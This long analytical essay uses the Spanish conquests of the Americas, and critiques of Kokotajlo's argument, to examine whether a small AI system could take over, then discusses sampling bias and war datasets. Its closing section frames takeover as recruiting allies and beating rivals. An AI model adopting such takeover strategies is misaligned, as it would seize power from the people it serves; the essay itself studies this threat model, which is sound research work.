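Steel, horses and guns were clearly not enough to win. It is harder to say how much they contributed, because every Spanish expedition had them. The best evidence comes from Tlaxcala, which had fought the Aztecs for decades without breaking their power and then helped to destroy it within two years of meeting the Spaniards. Something the Spaniards brought must have mattered, though it was probably not mainly their armour. In his talk, Kokotajlo said that many of them gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

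Kokotajlo came to consider horses the Spaniards' most important weapon, and thought that learning to use pikes against cavalry was probably the biggest thing the Aztecs could have done to stop the Spaniards. The Mapuche did learn to use pikes this way, and later rode horses themselves.

Experience did not guarantee success either. De Soto failed despite having more of it than Cortés, who had never commanded an expedition before 1519. A defender of Kokotajlo's explanation could reply that the gap in experience between the two sides matters more than how much the invaders had. That fits the results better, since the Inca had heard nothing about the fall of Tenochtitlán, whereas people in northern Florida had fought Narváez eleven years before de Soto arrived. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, a reader cited Jared Diamond's view that the conquistadors won by doing things the Inca could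 not imagine, such as inviting an emperor to talks and kidnapping him. Diamond attributes the Spaniards' wider knowledge partly to writing, but another reader pointed out that Pizarro was illiterate and that the Aztecs had writing. The element of surprise had also faded by 1536, when Manco Inca's warriors had studied the Spaniards for more than three years and were using captured weapons, but they still failed to retake Cuzco.

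Capturing a ruler gave Cortés control of Tenochtitlán for about seven months, until the Aztecs turned to Moctezuma's brother Cuitláhuac and drove the Spaniards out. The Spaniards also conquered Cuba and Guatemala, where no one ruled the whole territory whom they could capture. Esen, the Oirat leader who captured a Ming emperor in 1449, failed to take China.

Access to the sea doesn't reliably separate the successful conquests from the failures. It mattered a great deal in Mexico, where ships kept arriving at Veracruz with men, horses and gunpowder after the Aztecs expelled Cortés from Tenochtitlan. But Montejo lost the Yucatán Peninsula despite having a coastal base at Campeche, and Quesada conquered the Colombian highlands hundreds of miles from the nearest port.

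That leaves allies and a single ruler, which both match the results in all four columns. These cases can't show which mattered more, but two others offer some evidence that allies did. Guatemala had several rival kingdoms, and Pedro de Alvarado conquered it with thousands of warriors from central Mexico and the support of one Maya kingdom against another. Northern Yucatán had no emperor to capture either, and it also fell to an army with Maya allies.

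### The allies at Tenochtitlán

Just before the siege of 1521, Cortés counted 86 Spanish horsemen, 118 men with crossbows or guns, and about 700 foot soldiers. They made up at most about one percent of his army. Kokotajlo's upper figure of 200,000 native allies probably exaggerates the fighting strength, because only so many warriors could fit on the causeways into the city. But the allies also filled in canals, carried food, patrolled in canoes and cut off the city's supplies, none of which 900 men could have done alone.

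Some of the cities around the lake joined Cortés in 1521 because he was winning, but Tlaxcala's earlier alliance with him was a cause of his victory. Tlaxcala allied with Cortés in September 1519, after weeks of fighting him and before he had won any victory over the Aztecs. It also took him back in July 1520, when he most needed the alliance because he had just lost most of his army. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) recounts that the Aztecs then tried to rally all the native kingdoms against the Spaniards, and that the Tlaxcalan ruler Maxixcatzin persuaded his people to stay loyal. If he had failed, Cortés would probably have died that summer.

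In his talk, Kokotajlo described takeover as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer persuades people to obey him, partly by beating rivals in battle and partly by becoming the claimant everyone expects others to support. The newcomer doesn't have to beat all his rivals at once, because each victory brings him allies for the next fight and some rivals change sides without fighting.

A reader of the talk compared the recruitment of allies to an epidemic. If each ally brings in 1.2 more on average, the tenth round brings in about six times as many people as the invader started with. At 0.8, the tenth round brings in only about a tenth as many, and recruitment dies out. On this model, how much an invader conquers depends less on the size of his advantage than on whether each ally brings in more than one other, and after that on how many people there are to recruit. Kokotajlo agreed, and dropped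 his earlier idea of describing the conquistadors' advantage as a simple multiple of their numbers.

Under this model, de Soto plausibly failed despite winning most of his battles because an ally in one chiefdom had little influence in the next. The model also weakens the claim that a modest superiority is enough, since the same superiority can produce an empire in one place but nothing in another.

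Kokotajlo offered a simpler explanation for the failures when asked in June 2020 whether any would-be conquistadors had failed, guessing that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. That describes Narváez fairly well, but not Montejo, who found large towns and lost them to the people who lived there.

### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett thought Kokotajlo had missed the main cause. Citing Diamond, Alfred Crosby and Charles Mann, he argued that epidemics from the Old World had destroyed American societies, and that European technology and strategy had mattered relatively little. He noted that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs or the Inca. Africans, unlike Native Americans, had long been exposed to the same diseases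 as Europeans. If he is right, the conquests are weak evidence of what a slightly more capable AI system could do, and are instead a reason to worry about AI systems that create pandemics.

Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that even a terrible epidemic left the Spaniards vastly outnumbered. If disease cut the empires' strength by 90 percent, a force that had seemed able to take a region 10,000 times its size could really take only one 1,000 times its size in a time of chaos. He found that almost as striking, since civil wars and other chaos are common.

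Barnett doubted that a society that loses 90 percent of its people is simply one-tenth as strong. He thought its chain of command would collapse, and he could imagine an Inca expedition conquering Madrid if 90 percent of Spaniards had died. A third reader suggested that the two men disagreed about how much power a state loses when 90 percent of its population dies, with Kokotajlo thinking about 90 percent and Barnett thinking 99.9 percent or more. Both accepted this summary. Kokotajlo also added disease and disruption to the essay as a possible third factor.

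PBS's *How smallpox devastated the Aztecs* attributes most of the destruction to epidemics and less to weapons and tactics, but the figure of 90 percent is far too high for Mexico in 1521. EBSCO's *Aztec Empire smallpox epidemic* estimates that between a third and a half of the population died in 1520 and 1521. The highest estimates of the population's decline cover the whole century, including deaths that came too late to help Cortés. Discover's *Megadeath in Mexico* describes the epidemiologist Rodolfo Acuña-Soto's puzzlement at massive deaths 20 and then 55 years after the Spaniards arrived.

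Historians have disputed even the toll of the first smallpox epidemic. Francis Brooks argued that it was a mild outbreak of the kind common in Europe, and that later writers copied a Franciscan friar's exaggerations. McCaa checked Brooks's sources along with many others in Spanish and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and concluded that Brooks had misread them. Nearly everyone in Spain caught smallpox as a child, but in Mexico it struck adults and children together, so often nobody was left to fetch water or prepare food, and many people starved. McCaa thinks the epidemic killed between a tenth and a half of the population, perhaps near the middle of that range.

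He also reconstructs the route smallpox took. It landed near Veracruz in April or May 1520 with the Narváez expedition, which had come to arrest Cortés, and reached Tenochtitlán in September or October. Verza (2020) describes inhabitants pulling down houses on top of the dead because they were afraid to move the bodies. The outbreak in the city lasted about sixty days.

Kokotajlo pointed out that Cortés had captured the emperor and allied with Tlaxcala before smallpox reached Tenochtitlán, which is a strong argument against attributing the conquest entirely to disease. But the Aztecs also drove him out before the epidemic, and he took the city only after it had struck.

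The smallpox epidemic could have helped Cortés in several ways. It killed Cuitláhuac, who had led the Aztecs against the Spaniards, after he had ruled for about eighty days. Kokotajlo thought the next ruler, Cuauhtémoc, seemed just as competent. But McCaa stresses that new Aztec rulers had to prove themselves by raiding subject towns, and that the young Cuauhtémoc had no time to do so before Cortés began winning those towns over, often by diplomacy. Bernal Díaz, who fought under Cortés, recalled that the Spaniards entered Texcoco unopposed partly because many warriors were still too weak from smallpox to fight. Another veteran testified that the disease had killed more than a quarter of the people and hastened the end of the war.

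Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, including Maxixcatzin and lords of Chalco. If the war was mainly a contest between two native coalitions, deaths on both sides partly cancelled out, and the ratio of Spaniards to Aztecs matters much less than either Barnett or Kokotajlo assumed. If the coalitions began equal in size, an epidemic that killed 30 percent of each would leave them equal, but one that killed 20 percent of one and 40 percent of the other would give the first a four-to-three advantage.

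Nobody knows whether smallpox death rates differed between Tlaxcala and Tenochtitlán, but nursing could have made them differ. In a smallpox epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898 and 1899, McCaa reports a death rate of 6 percent among patients who accepted care and 74 percent in a settlement that refused it. Spaniards knew how to nurse smallpox patients and were living in Tlaxcala while the epidemic spread. No source records whether they nursed their allies, but no surviving Spaniards were in Tenochtitlán to nurse the sick there.

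Disease, like steel, was not enough by itself to give the Spaniards a conquest, since some of their failures also followed epidemics. Montejo's 1527 invasion of Yucatán failed even though disease had struck the region several years earlier. A Spanish judge who stopped at Cozumel, an island off Yucatán, in 1520 found very few inhabitants left and blamed smallpox, as McCaa reports, and Maya accounts describe a plague of pustules on the mainland in the same period. De Soto's expedition also failed, although his men found empty towns near Cofitachequi. People nearby blamed a pestilence two years earlier, but nobody knows whether it came from Europe.

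Africa is a poor test of either side's view. Disease there spared the defenders but killed the invaders and their horses, as happened to Barreto's expedition on the Zambezi. Kokotajlo argued that this helped his case, because it means that weapons were not the reason Europeans failed in Africa for so long. Asia should be a better test, since its people had been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. No small European force overthrew a large inland state there before Plassey. Barnett would expect this, but Kokotajlo's explanation predicts it equally well, because Asian armies also had steel, horses and guns.

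### Kokotajlo's predictions

The table lists the predictions to which Kokotajlo attached a confidence before reading Prescott, with his own verdicts.

| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed within a factor of ten as many of Cortés's allies as of his enemies | 80% | Yes |
| Cortés had a better than one-in-ten chance without disease | 80% | Yes |
| The book would show disease later helping the Spaniards keep control | 60% | Between unclear and no |
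| Cortés knew more than Aztec leaders about earlier encounters with Europeans | 90% | Probably yes |
| The Aztecs understood the enemy's weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards did | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Armour mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No, horses came first |
| Disease in Peru mattered mainly by reducing Inca numbers and starting a civil war | 70% | Yes |
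| Pizarro designed his strategy from Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes |
| The Inca knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs | 50% | Yes |

Kokotajlo counted seven of his ten predictions as correct or probably correct, close to the 6.85 implied by his stated confidence. That is good calibration, but he was judging himself, and a reader complained that the criteria were vague. For example, Prescott gives no figures for deaths among the allies, so Kokotajlo based his first "yes" on reports that the disease ravaged Tlaxcala and killed some prominent people there.

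He was also surprised by how good the Aztecs' intelligence gathering was. Their leaders had tracked Cortés closely from the moment he arrived in their territory, which weakens the idea that the Spaniards simply knew more.

Kokotajlo may have judged his 60 percent prediction too harshly, and he admitted that he might have forgotten to look for evidence. McCaa quotes a letter in which Cortés told the king that many chieftains were dying of smallpox and that people wanted him to appoint their successors. Cortés had a motive to exaggerate his popularity, but if the letter is even roughly true, the epidemic let him choose rulers in towns he had not conquered. That evidence would have supported the prediction but weakened Kokotajlo's wider case.

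In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo wrote that the criticism about disease seemed to have been "pretty wrong". He has good grounds for rejecting the claim that disease explains nearly all of the conquerors' success. But his reading does not show that Cortés would probably have won the second campaign without the disease, and he left that question open in his own estimate after finishing Prescott.

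### The Black Death test

Kokotajlo also proposed testing the importance of disease with a case outside the Americas, the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. If mass death was the reason small bands of outsiders could seize states, similar takeovers should have happened in Europe at that time. He predicted that there had been few or none, but said that finding many would be good evidence that disease was important.

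No well-known case from those years contradicts him. King Louis of Hungary conquered Naples in early 1348, but he led a royal army, and he went home a few months later as the plague spread. In Italy, companies of several thousand mercenaries extorted money from cities without taking over their governments. The Ottomans come closest, since they entered Europe as allies of one side in a Byzantine civil war and seized Gallipoli in 1354, seven years after the plague reached Constantinople. But they already had a state just across the water, and they took almost another century to capture Constantinople. Perhaps the best medieval example of what Kokotajlo was looking for came without a plague, in 1311, when a company of several thousand mercenaries, mostly Catalans, defeated their former employer and took over the duchy of Athens.

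In the fourteenth century, England and France lost about as large a share of their people as McCaa thinks likely for Mexico, and they went on fighting each other. This counts against Barnett's suggestion that a state's chain of command would break down, at least at those death rates. Europeans at the time didn't know what was killing them, although Barnett had argued that the same ignorance left the Aztecs worse placed.

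However, the Black Death lacked the most important feature of the American conquests. It killed invaders as readily as defenders, and no group of outsiders had both immunity and unfamiliar weapons. Barnett could also have predicted that no takeovers would follow. The comparison therefore shows that mass death is not enough by itself for a takeover, as the failures in Yucatán also suggest, but it provides little evidence about what happens when only one side is dying.

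### Many causes and few independent cases

Matching causes to results in this way can easily mislead. The comparison of Mexico, Peru, Yucatán and North America considers six possible causes in four cases. Suppose none of the six had any effect, and a coin toss decided whether each was present in each case. A given cause would then have a 1 in 16 chance of being present in both successes and absent from both failures. The chance that at least one of the six would fit this pattern is 1 − (15/16)⁶, or about 32 percent.

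The list of six possible causes is also incomplete. Mexico and Peru had gold, which kept soldiers from leaving, and Yucatán had none. The Aztecs and Inca grew and stored enough food to feed an invading army. Both ruled over peoples who resented them and could raise large armies of their own, whereas Montejo found small rivals divided among themselves. With twenty possible causes, the chance of at least one perfect match by luck rises to about 72 percent.

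There are also fewer than four independent cases. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before sailing, according to Kokotajlo's reading of Prescott. If Pizarro's victory counts as a repetition of Cortés's, three cases remain, and the chance that at least one of the original six causes would match them all by luck is about 55 percent. De Soto had learned from Pizarro, and Montejo from Cortés. Guatemala helps to distinguish the effect of allies from that of a single ruler, but it is not a separate trial either, because Alvarado had served under Cortés and brought many of his warriors from lands Cortés had just conquered.

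## What an unbiased sample would contain, and what existing datasets show

Telling six possible causes apart takes far more than four cases. Researchers should draw those cases from a list of attempted conquests, called a sampling frame, compiled by a rule that ignores outcomes, so that it includes Narváez for the same reason as Cortés. Compiling the list involves a series of decisions, several of which can double or halve the success rate.

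### What to count

A researcher could count attempts, as in the table of 23 Spanish expeditions. She could also count contact episodes, which are first or early sustained meetings between two societies, whether or not either tried to conquer the other. Or she could count pairs of societies, so that Spain and the Maya of northern Yucatán appear once, no matter how often they fought.

The choice of unit matters even for a single place. Northern Yucatán, where the Montejos succeeded on the third attempt, counts as one success if the unit is a pair. If the unit is a contact episode, the episode began in 1517 and counts as a failure after ten years but a success after fifty.

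The safest plan is to keep all three in the same records. Each pair of societies gets an entry with the date of first contact, with every later attempt listed under it. Anyone can then calculate the rate they need and see how much the choice of unit affects it.

### Rules for entry

The conquest argument is about small forces, so the researcher needs a rule for size, and she should apply it to the force that arrived. Cortés would not qualify if he were measured by the army with which he besieged Tenochtitlán. She should measure the defenders by population estimates instead of battle reports, because chroniclers often exaggerated the size of enemy armies.

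If the sample is limited to targets with at least several million people, only two of the 23 Spanish attempts counted earlier clearly qualify. The researcher then has to look for the rest of the cases on other continents.

Technical advantages are easier to record fairly as an inventory (steel, horses, guns, ocean-going ships) than as a judgement about which side was superior, because people who know that the invaders won tend to rate their weapons highly. To reduce this bias, a second person could rate each side's technology from an account that stops at the landing and leaves out the names. This would usually work for obscure expeditions such as Diego Gutiérrez's, but any historian would still recognise Cortés.

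Intent is the hardest of these to handle. Velázquez's instructions to Cortés covered exploration and trade, Quesada's licence only allowed him to explore, and the East India Company sent Clive to recover Calcutta. A rule that required orders to conquer would therefore exclude three of the best-known successes. But a rule that admits anyone who turned out to be a conqueror selects on the outcome, because a captain who would have seized a kingdom but was driven off by archers when he landed looks like a trader in the records.

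A better sample would include every armed party above a fixed size, say 50 men, that entered the territory, and would record its stated purpose separately. Under that rule Hernández de Córdoba's voyage to Yucatán counts, and so do Pizarro's first two voyages. Adding those two to the table of Spanish attempts gives 7 strict successes in 25, or 28 percent instead of 30.

Researchers also need a rule for choosing the region and period, since people usually pick sixteenth-century Spain and Portugal because their conquests are famous. A researcher could divide the world into regions and the past thousand years into half-centuries, draw some of the combinations at random, and search each one thoroughly, spending as long on an obscure coast as on Mexico.

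Kokotajlo defended his choice of cases by noting that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. The result changes if the sample includes large states from the rest of the world outside Europe. In 1500, ten such states were Ming China, Korea, Japan, the Delhi sultanate, Vijayanagara in southern India, the Ottoman empire, Mamluk Egypt, Songhai in West Africa, and the Aztec and Inca empires. By 1600, small European forces had overthrown two of the ten, the Aztec and Inca empires.

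A third, Songhai, fell to Moroccans. In 1591 about 4,000 soldiers, many of them with firearms, crossed the Sahara, defeated a much larger Songhai army at Tondibi and occupied the empire's main cities, though part of Songhai held out further down the Niger. In 1526 Babur, a prince from Central Asia, captured Delhi with perhaps 12,000 men. The rate is 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on whether only Europeans count and how small the force has to be. Songhai is arguably a better precedent for Kokotajlo's argument than Afonso's ports are, because it was a large inland empire, but a search limited to Europeans would miss it.

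### The same conquests in different frames

The table shows Spanish expeditions in the Americas under several frames, using the strict definition of success wherever the definition affects the count. The territory rows treat Yucatán as one territory and Florida and its surroundings as another.

| Frame | Cases | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two largest empires, one attempt each | 2 | 2 | 100% |
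| Same empires, every voyage and campaign | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| All attempts in the hand-picked table | 23 | 7 | 30% |
| First attempt on each territory | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| Territories, after the last attempt on each | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| Licences of 1529–40 that allowed slaves | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| The same licences, if an expedition is known | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| All 75 licences of the century | 75 | At least 6 | At least 8% |

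The rates run from 30 to 50 percent in all but the first and last rows. The first row has only two cases. The rate in the last row is a minimum, because nobody has traced what happened to most of the licence holders.

The table has no row for all the peoples the Spaniards met, because the rate would depend almost entirely on who counts as a people. De Soto crossed the lands of dozens of chiefdoms. If Florida is counted as 30 chiefdoms, none of which he conquered, instead of as one territory, the rate by territory drops from 50 percent to 16 percent (7 in 43). Northern Yucatán had about sixteen provinces, and the Spaniards eventually held nearly all of them. Counting those separately as well raises the rate to 38 percent (22 in 58). The Inca empire had about eighty provinces, many of them home to peoples the Inca had conquered only a few generations before. If each of those counts too, the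 rate is 74 percent (101 in 137).

None of these figures is wrong, but the researcher needs to apply one rule to both Florida and Peru. Splitting up only Florida would make the invaders look weak, because each small society would count as much as a large one. The researcher could count each government that was independent when the invaders arrived, which would make the Inca empire one case and de Soto's route several dozen. Weighting the cases by population would make the invaders look stronger, since by common estimates more than half the people of the Americas in 1492 lived in Mexico and the Andes.

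### Meetings that did not become conquests

A list of takeover attempts leaves out cases where strangers arrived and nobody tried to take over. In 1541, for example, about 400 Portuguese soldiers with muskets landed on the Red Sea coast to help the emperor of Ethiopia, who had lost most of his country to the neighbouring sultanate of Adal. Their commander and many of his men died, but in 1543 the survivors helped the emperor defeat and kill Adal's leader. They then settled in Ethiopia. Miller's method of collecting precedents leaves out cases like this, in which a ruler let a small, well-armed foreign force into his country in an emergency and kept his throne.

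The king of Kongo, in west-central Africa, received Portuguese sailors in the 1480s and became a Christian in 1491. The slave trade badly harmed his kingdom, and the Portuguese fought several wars with his successors, but Kongo remained independent for more than three centuries. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths soon learned to make them, and in 1639 the government expelled the Portuguese.

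Including encounters in which the newcomers didn't try to conquer lowers the success rate, because such newcomers very rarely end up ruling. Suppose newcomers meet 100 societies, attack 30 and conquer 10. They succeed in a third of their attempts but only a tenth of their meetings. Among the ten large states of 1500, the four that fell to small or fairly small forces had all been attacked by people who meant to rule them. As far as is known, no force of that size made a serious attempt to overthrow any of the other six before 1600. The success rate for these ten states would therefore be close to 100 percent per attempt, but it is 40 percent per state.

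The Tarascan ruler submitted to the Spaniards with little fighting, so a researcher who listed only battles would miss this case.

A captain who has already decided to invade needs the success rate among attempts, but people who have just seen unfamiliar ships offshore don't know what the crews want, so the rate of takeover among all meetings is more useful to them. They would also want to know why newcomers elsewhere held back, since a strong army of their own would protect them better than the newcomers' lack of interest. The record for each such episode should therefore include the reason, if the sources give one.

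### Expeditions that nobody remembers

The outcome also needs more than two categories. For contact episodes, these would include trade, alliance, payment of tribute, avoidance, defeat, a lasting foothold and control of most of the population. Recording each case's outcome after both ten and fifty years would show which results were temporary. Researchers should publish all these rules before coding the cases, as Kokotajlo did with his predictions about Prescott.

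Even then, some expeditions will be missing. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and count how many are marked. If most are, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake.

The same arithmetic works for lists of expeditions. Nine attempts in the hand-picked table began between 1529 and 1540. Nine of the thirteen licences from those years led to a known expedition. Five expeditions appear on both lists, so the estimated total is 9 × 9 ÷ 5, or about 16. The two lists together contain 13, which suggests that about three are missing from both.

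Doing this separately for successes and failures gives a rough test of whether failures are more likely to be forgotten. The table has three successes from those years and the licences have four, with two on both lists, which gives an estimated total of six. The table has six failures and the licences have five, with three on both lists, which gives an estimated total of ten. The estimated success rate is therefore 6 in 16, or 38 percent. Of the 13 known expeditions, five succeeded, which is also 38 percent.

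With so few cases, one more forgotten expedition could change the result. The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an expedition more likely to be on the other. This is probably false for famous expeditions, so 16 is likely to be too low. But the calculation takes little work, and a researcher with two longer lists could use it to estimate the number of lost failures instead of guessing.

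### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were independent cases. If several tribes had taken a custom from the same source, counting them separately would make the evidence look stronger than it was. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem.

The Spanish conquests have the same problem, because their leaders learned from one another. Defenders could do the same, and an epidemic could weaken several neighbouring peoples at once.

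One solution is to keep a single case from each group of related cases. In 1969 the anthropologists George Murdock and Douglas White published a standard sample of 186 societies, chosen so that close neighbours and relatives would not all be included. Keeping only the first Spanish attempt on each territory is a similar approach. It removes the repeated failures in Florida, but not the link between Mexico and Peru.

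Another solution is to keep all the cases but treat them as providing less information. Suppose attempts come in groups of four, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5, which is 2.5. The 23 attempts then provide as much information as about nine independent ones, and the range of true success rates compatible with the results widens from 16–51 percent to about 11–62 percent.

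The group sizes and the correlation are both guesses. Some cases are also negatively correlated, as when Pizarro's success made Montejo's failure more likely, and for these the usual correction is too large. A researcher could record who had served with whom, who had interviewed whom and which expeditions competed for the same recruits, and then estimate the correlations instead of assuming them.

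### Wars between unequal powers

Of the large datasets of wars that political scientists have built, the one that sounds closest to the conquest argument is about weak states that beat strong ones. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) lists 197 wars between 1800 and 1998. Arreguín-Toft measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because great powers have commitments elsewhere. He included a war only if the stronger side was still at least five times as powerful and the fighting killed an average of 1,000 people a year in battle.

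The stronger side usually won, but less often as time went on. Arreguín-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, gives these figures:

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% |

The overall rate of 71.5 percent therefore describes neither the first half-century nor the last. A base rate for conquest could change over time in the same way, and pooling five centuries of data would hide the change.

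Arreguín-Toft explains the weak side's victories by strategy. A strong army that seeks battle tends to win against an opponent who also fights in the open, and tends to lose against guerrillas, who make the war drag on. Strong sides won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same general approach and 37 percent of those in which the approaches differed. Mismatched wars rose from 5.9 percent of the total in the first period to 22.2 percent in the last. If those two win rates had stayed constant, this change would have lowered the strong side's overall win rate by only about 6 percentage points. It fell by 39, so most of the decline must have another cause.

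We can learn very little about Cortés from these figures, because Arreguín-Toft's theory assumes that the strong side attacks, whereas in the conquest argument the weak side does. He cites the political scientist T. V. Paul, who counted 20 wars started by the weaker side between 394 BC and 1993. Paul used a much lower threshold for inequality, and only 11 of his wars are among Arreguín-Toft's 197. Most of the weak winners in Arreguín-Toft's dataset were trying to keep an invader out or end foreign rule. He also counted stalemates as losses for the strong side, so some of the weak "winners" only avoided defeat.

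Another difficulty is that the dataset measures the power of whole states rather than of the forces that fought. In 1893 a private company's force of about 700 men with machine guns, helped by African allies, brought down the Ndebele kingdom in what is now Zimbabwe. Kokotajlo could reasonably cite this as a victory for a small force, but in the dataset it is a victory for the strong side, because that side is Britain. By the same measure, the conquest of Mexico would be a war between Spain, with perhaps seven million people, and an empire of several million, so it might not count as unequal.

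Arreguín-Toft also left out the few wars in which the balance of forces moved sharply towards equality during the fighting. That makes sense because he wanted to know how a side wins while it remains weak. But Cortés led a small force that grew by recruiting allies, so the dataset would miss the most relevant successes even if it went back to 1500.

Some of the nineteenth-century wars could still be useful if a researcher replaced each empire's total strength with the number of soldiers it sent. Many routine colonial victories would probably then count as victories by small forces, though these soldiers often had a far greater technical advantage than Cortés did and were backed by an empire that could send more.

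### Insurgents and colonial armies

Rebels sometimes start with a few dozen people and end up governing a country, so they are another possible comparison. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. Each involved a non-state group using guerrilla warfare, at least 1,000 battle deaths, and at least 100 casualties on each side. The paper counts an insurgency as a win for the government if the government made no political concessions, a draw if it met some of the rebels' demands, and a loss if it met nearly all of them.

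Great powers won 81 percent of these wars before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards. For other states the figures were 80 and 33 percent. Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline mainly to mechanisation. Nineteenth-century armies took their food from the local population, often brutally, and got to know local people in the process. Soldiers who arrive in vehicles with their own supplies have less contact with local people, so they find it harder to tell rebels from bystanders. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, disputed explanations based on how armies are organised and looked for the cause in colonialism instead.

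Great powers failed to win 60 percent of insurgencies after 1918, but this doesn't mean that a small band has a 60 percent chance of taking over a state. Many of those insurgencies ended in compromise, and many of the others won independence from a distant empire. The casualty rule also excludes most groups that failed early. Fidel Castro landed in Cuba in December 1956 with 81 companions, lost most of them within days, and was in power by January 1959. Arreguín-Toft lists his war as a victory for the weak side. Che Guevara tried to repeat it in Bolivia in 1966 with about 50 fighters, and the army captured and killed him the following year. Too few people died for his attempt to qualify for either dataset.

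Datasets can leave out easy victories for the same reason. Pizarro lost no men when he captured Atahualpa, and fewer than 30 of the Company's soldiers died at Plassey. Neither invader suffered the 100 casualties that Lyall and Wilson require of each side. A threshold based on deaths partly selects wars by their outcome, because deaths are part of how a war turns out. The size of the force that set out is a better criterion for the conquest argument.

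Lyall and Wilson found 105 insurgencies from before 1900, but because records are missing they call this "surely an undercount", especially where a government wiped out the rebels and their society. Of their 286 cases, 135 appeared in none of the four existing datasets they started from. This is partly because three of those datasets concentrated on the years after 1945, but the gap still shows how much a researcher can miss by relying on an existing list.

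A more recent dataset, from MacDonald's *Civilized Barbarism* (2023), covers only colonial wars. It contains 193 cases of a state taking part in one between 1816 and 2003. It includes wars that European states or other great powers fought outside Europe against peoples they did not recognise as sovereign, and that killed at least 1,000 people in total. MacDonald took most of the cases from existing datasets, including the two above, and found 18 more in encyclopedias and histories.

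MacDonald collected the cases to study how states treated civilians, not who won. About 76 percent of the colonial powers targeted civilians, compared with 31 percent of states in wars between recognised states. An earlier study by Alexander Downes, using 84 wars, had put the colonial figure at 29 percent. MacDonald suspects that his figure is higher because he had a fuller list of wars and newer histories that uncovered abuses in campaigns once considered restrained. Estimates of how often conquests succeeded will probably differ by as much, depending on the wars and histories used.

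His dataset also begins three centuries after Cortés and leaves out conquests by states such as China and Egypt.

### Which countries Europeans colonised

Economists have come closest to counting contact episodes, because they include countries that Europeans never ruled. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) covers 111 countries with 95.4 percent of the world's population outside Europe. To explain which countries Western Europeans colonised and when, the economists tested each country's history of farming and government, its technology in 1500, its distance from Europe by sea and land, its latitude, and how well its climate suited malaria.

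*Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016) reports that Europeans were less likely to colonise societies with older states, older agriculture and better technology in 1500. In the paper's 2012 version, the factors it identified together accounted for more than half of the variation in whether Europeans colonised a country, and nearly half of the variation in when. That version also found that malaria delayed colonisation but had no clear effect on whether it eventually happened.

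This supports the critics who say that the Aztecs and Inca were unusually vulnerable. Most of the large states of 1500 had steel and guns, and Ertan and colleagues point out that China, Japan, Korea and Ottoman Turkey all escaped annexation. But the study compares whole countries over more than four centuries, during which Europeans could keep coming back with larger armies and better weapons, so its results don't mean that a small force always does better against people without a state. In the Americas, the Aztec and Inca empires fell within a few years, while the Mapuche and the chiefdoms of Florida drove out one expedition after another.

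The datasets also leave out failed expeditions, because they count each present-day country once, whether Europeans took it with their first expedition or their tenth. Colonial officials drew many of these countries' borders. Chile counts as colonised although the Mapuche held much of the south until the 1880s. Nor do the data show how many soldiers each conquest took.

*Land productivity and colonization* uses a similar design for 136 present-day countries between 1462 and 1922, and finds strong support for the idea that naturally productive land influenced colonisation. It defines colonisation as the creation of a "new and lasting" political organisation ruled from a distant mother country. Under that definition, a colony that collapsed after two years does not count as colonisation, so the dataset does not record the attempt.

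The measures in these studies could still improve a sample of attempts. A country's technology and history of government in 1500 don't depend on who later won, so a researcher could use them to estimate how hard each target was. Those estimates would help show whether small forces did badly in Kandy or Florida because those places were hard targets.

None of these datasets covers small outside forces that set out to take over a large society, which is the case the conquest argument concerns. They record wars according to the strength of the states involved, insurgencies according to their death toll, and countries according to whether an empire eventually ruled them. Combining the datasets would not fill this gap, because none of them lists the expeditions that failed.

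Estimating a success rate of around 30 percent to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 independent attempts, or about 200 if the attempts were as closely linked as in the example above. The 75 royal licences are the closest thing to an existing list to start from, but a researcher would still have to find out what happened to each licence holder, and then do the same for Portuguese, Dutch, English, Moroccan and Central Asian expeditions, most of which had no such licence.

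## What a measured success rate would say about AI takeover

Suppose a historian traced all 75 royal licences, added comparable expeditions from other countries, and arrived at a success rate that both sides accepted. How much that rate mattered would depend on which claim someone wanted to prove. Writers use Cortés and Pizarro to argue that a small AI system could take over, that it could do so without an overwhelming advantage, and that it is likely to take over.

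### What each claim needs

Selecting cases by their outcome doesn't weaken the claim that a small force can take over, since one success is enough to prove it. But the view Kokotajlo opposed was about taking over the whole world, and none of his conquerors did that. Cortés took one region, and he could get men and gunpowder from Spanish colonies that the Aztecs could not reach. His victory disproves the principle that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone he conquers, but someone could accept that and still think the whole world is a much harder target than Mexico. Kokotajlo warned that his case studies do not "prove anything about AI", though he found them suggestive.

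The weak form of the claim about advantages is that somebody once won with a modest advantage. One victory proves this if the advantage really was modest. A reader of the essay doubted that it was, citing a military historian who put Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of Old World farming societies.

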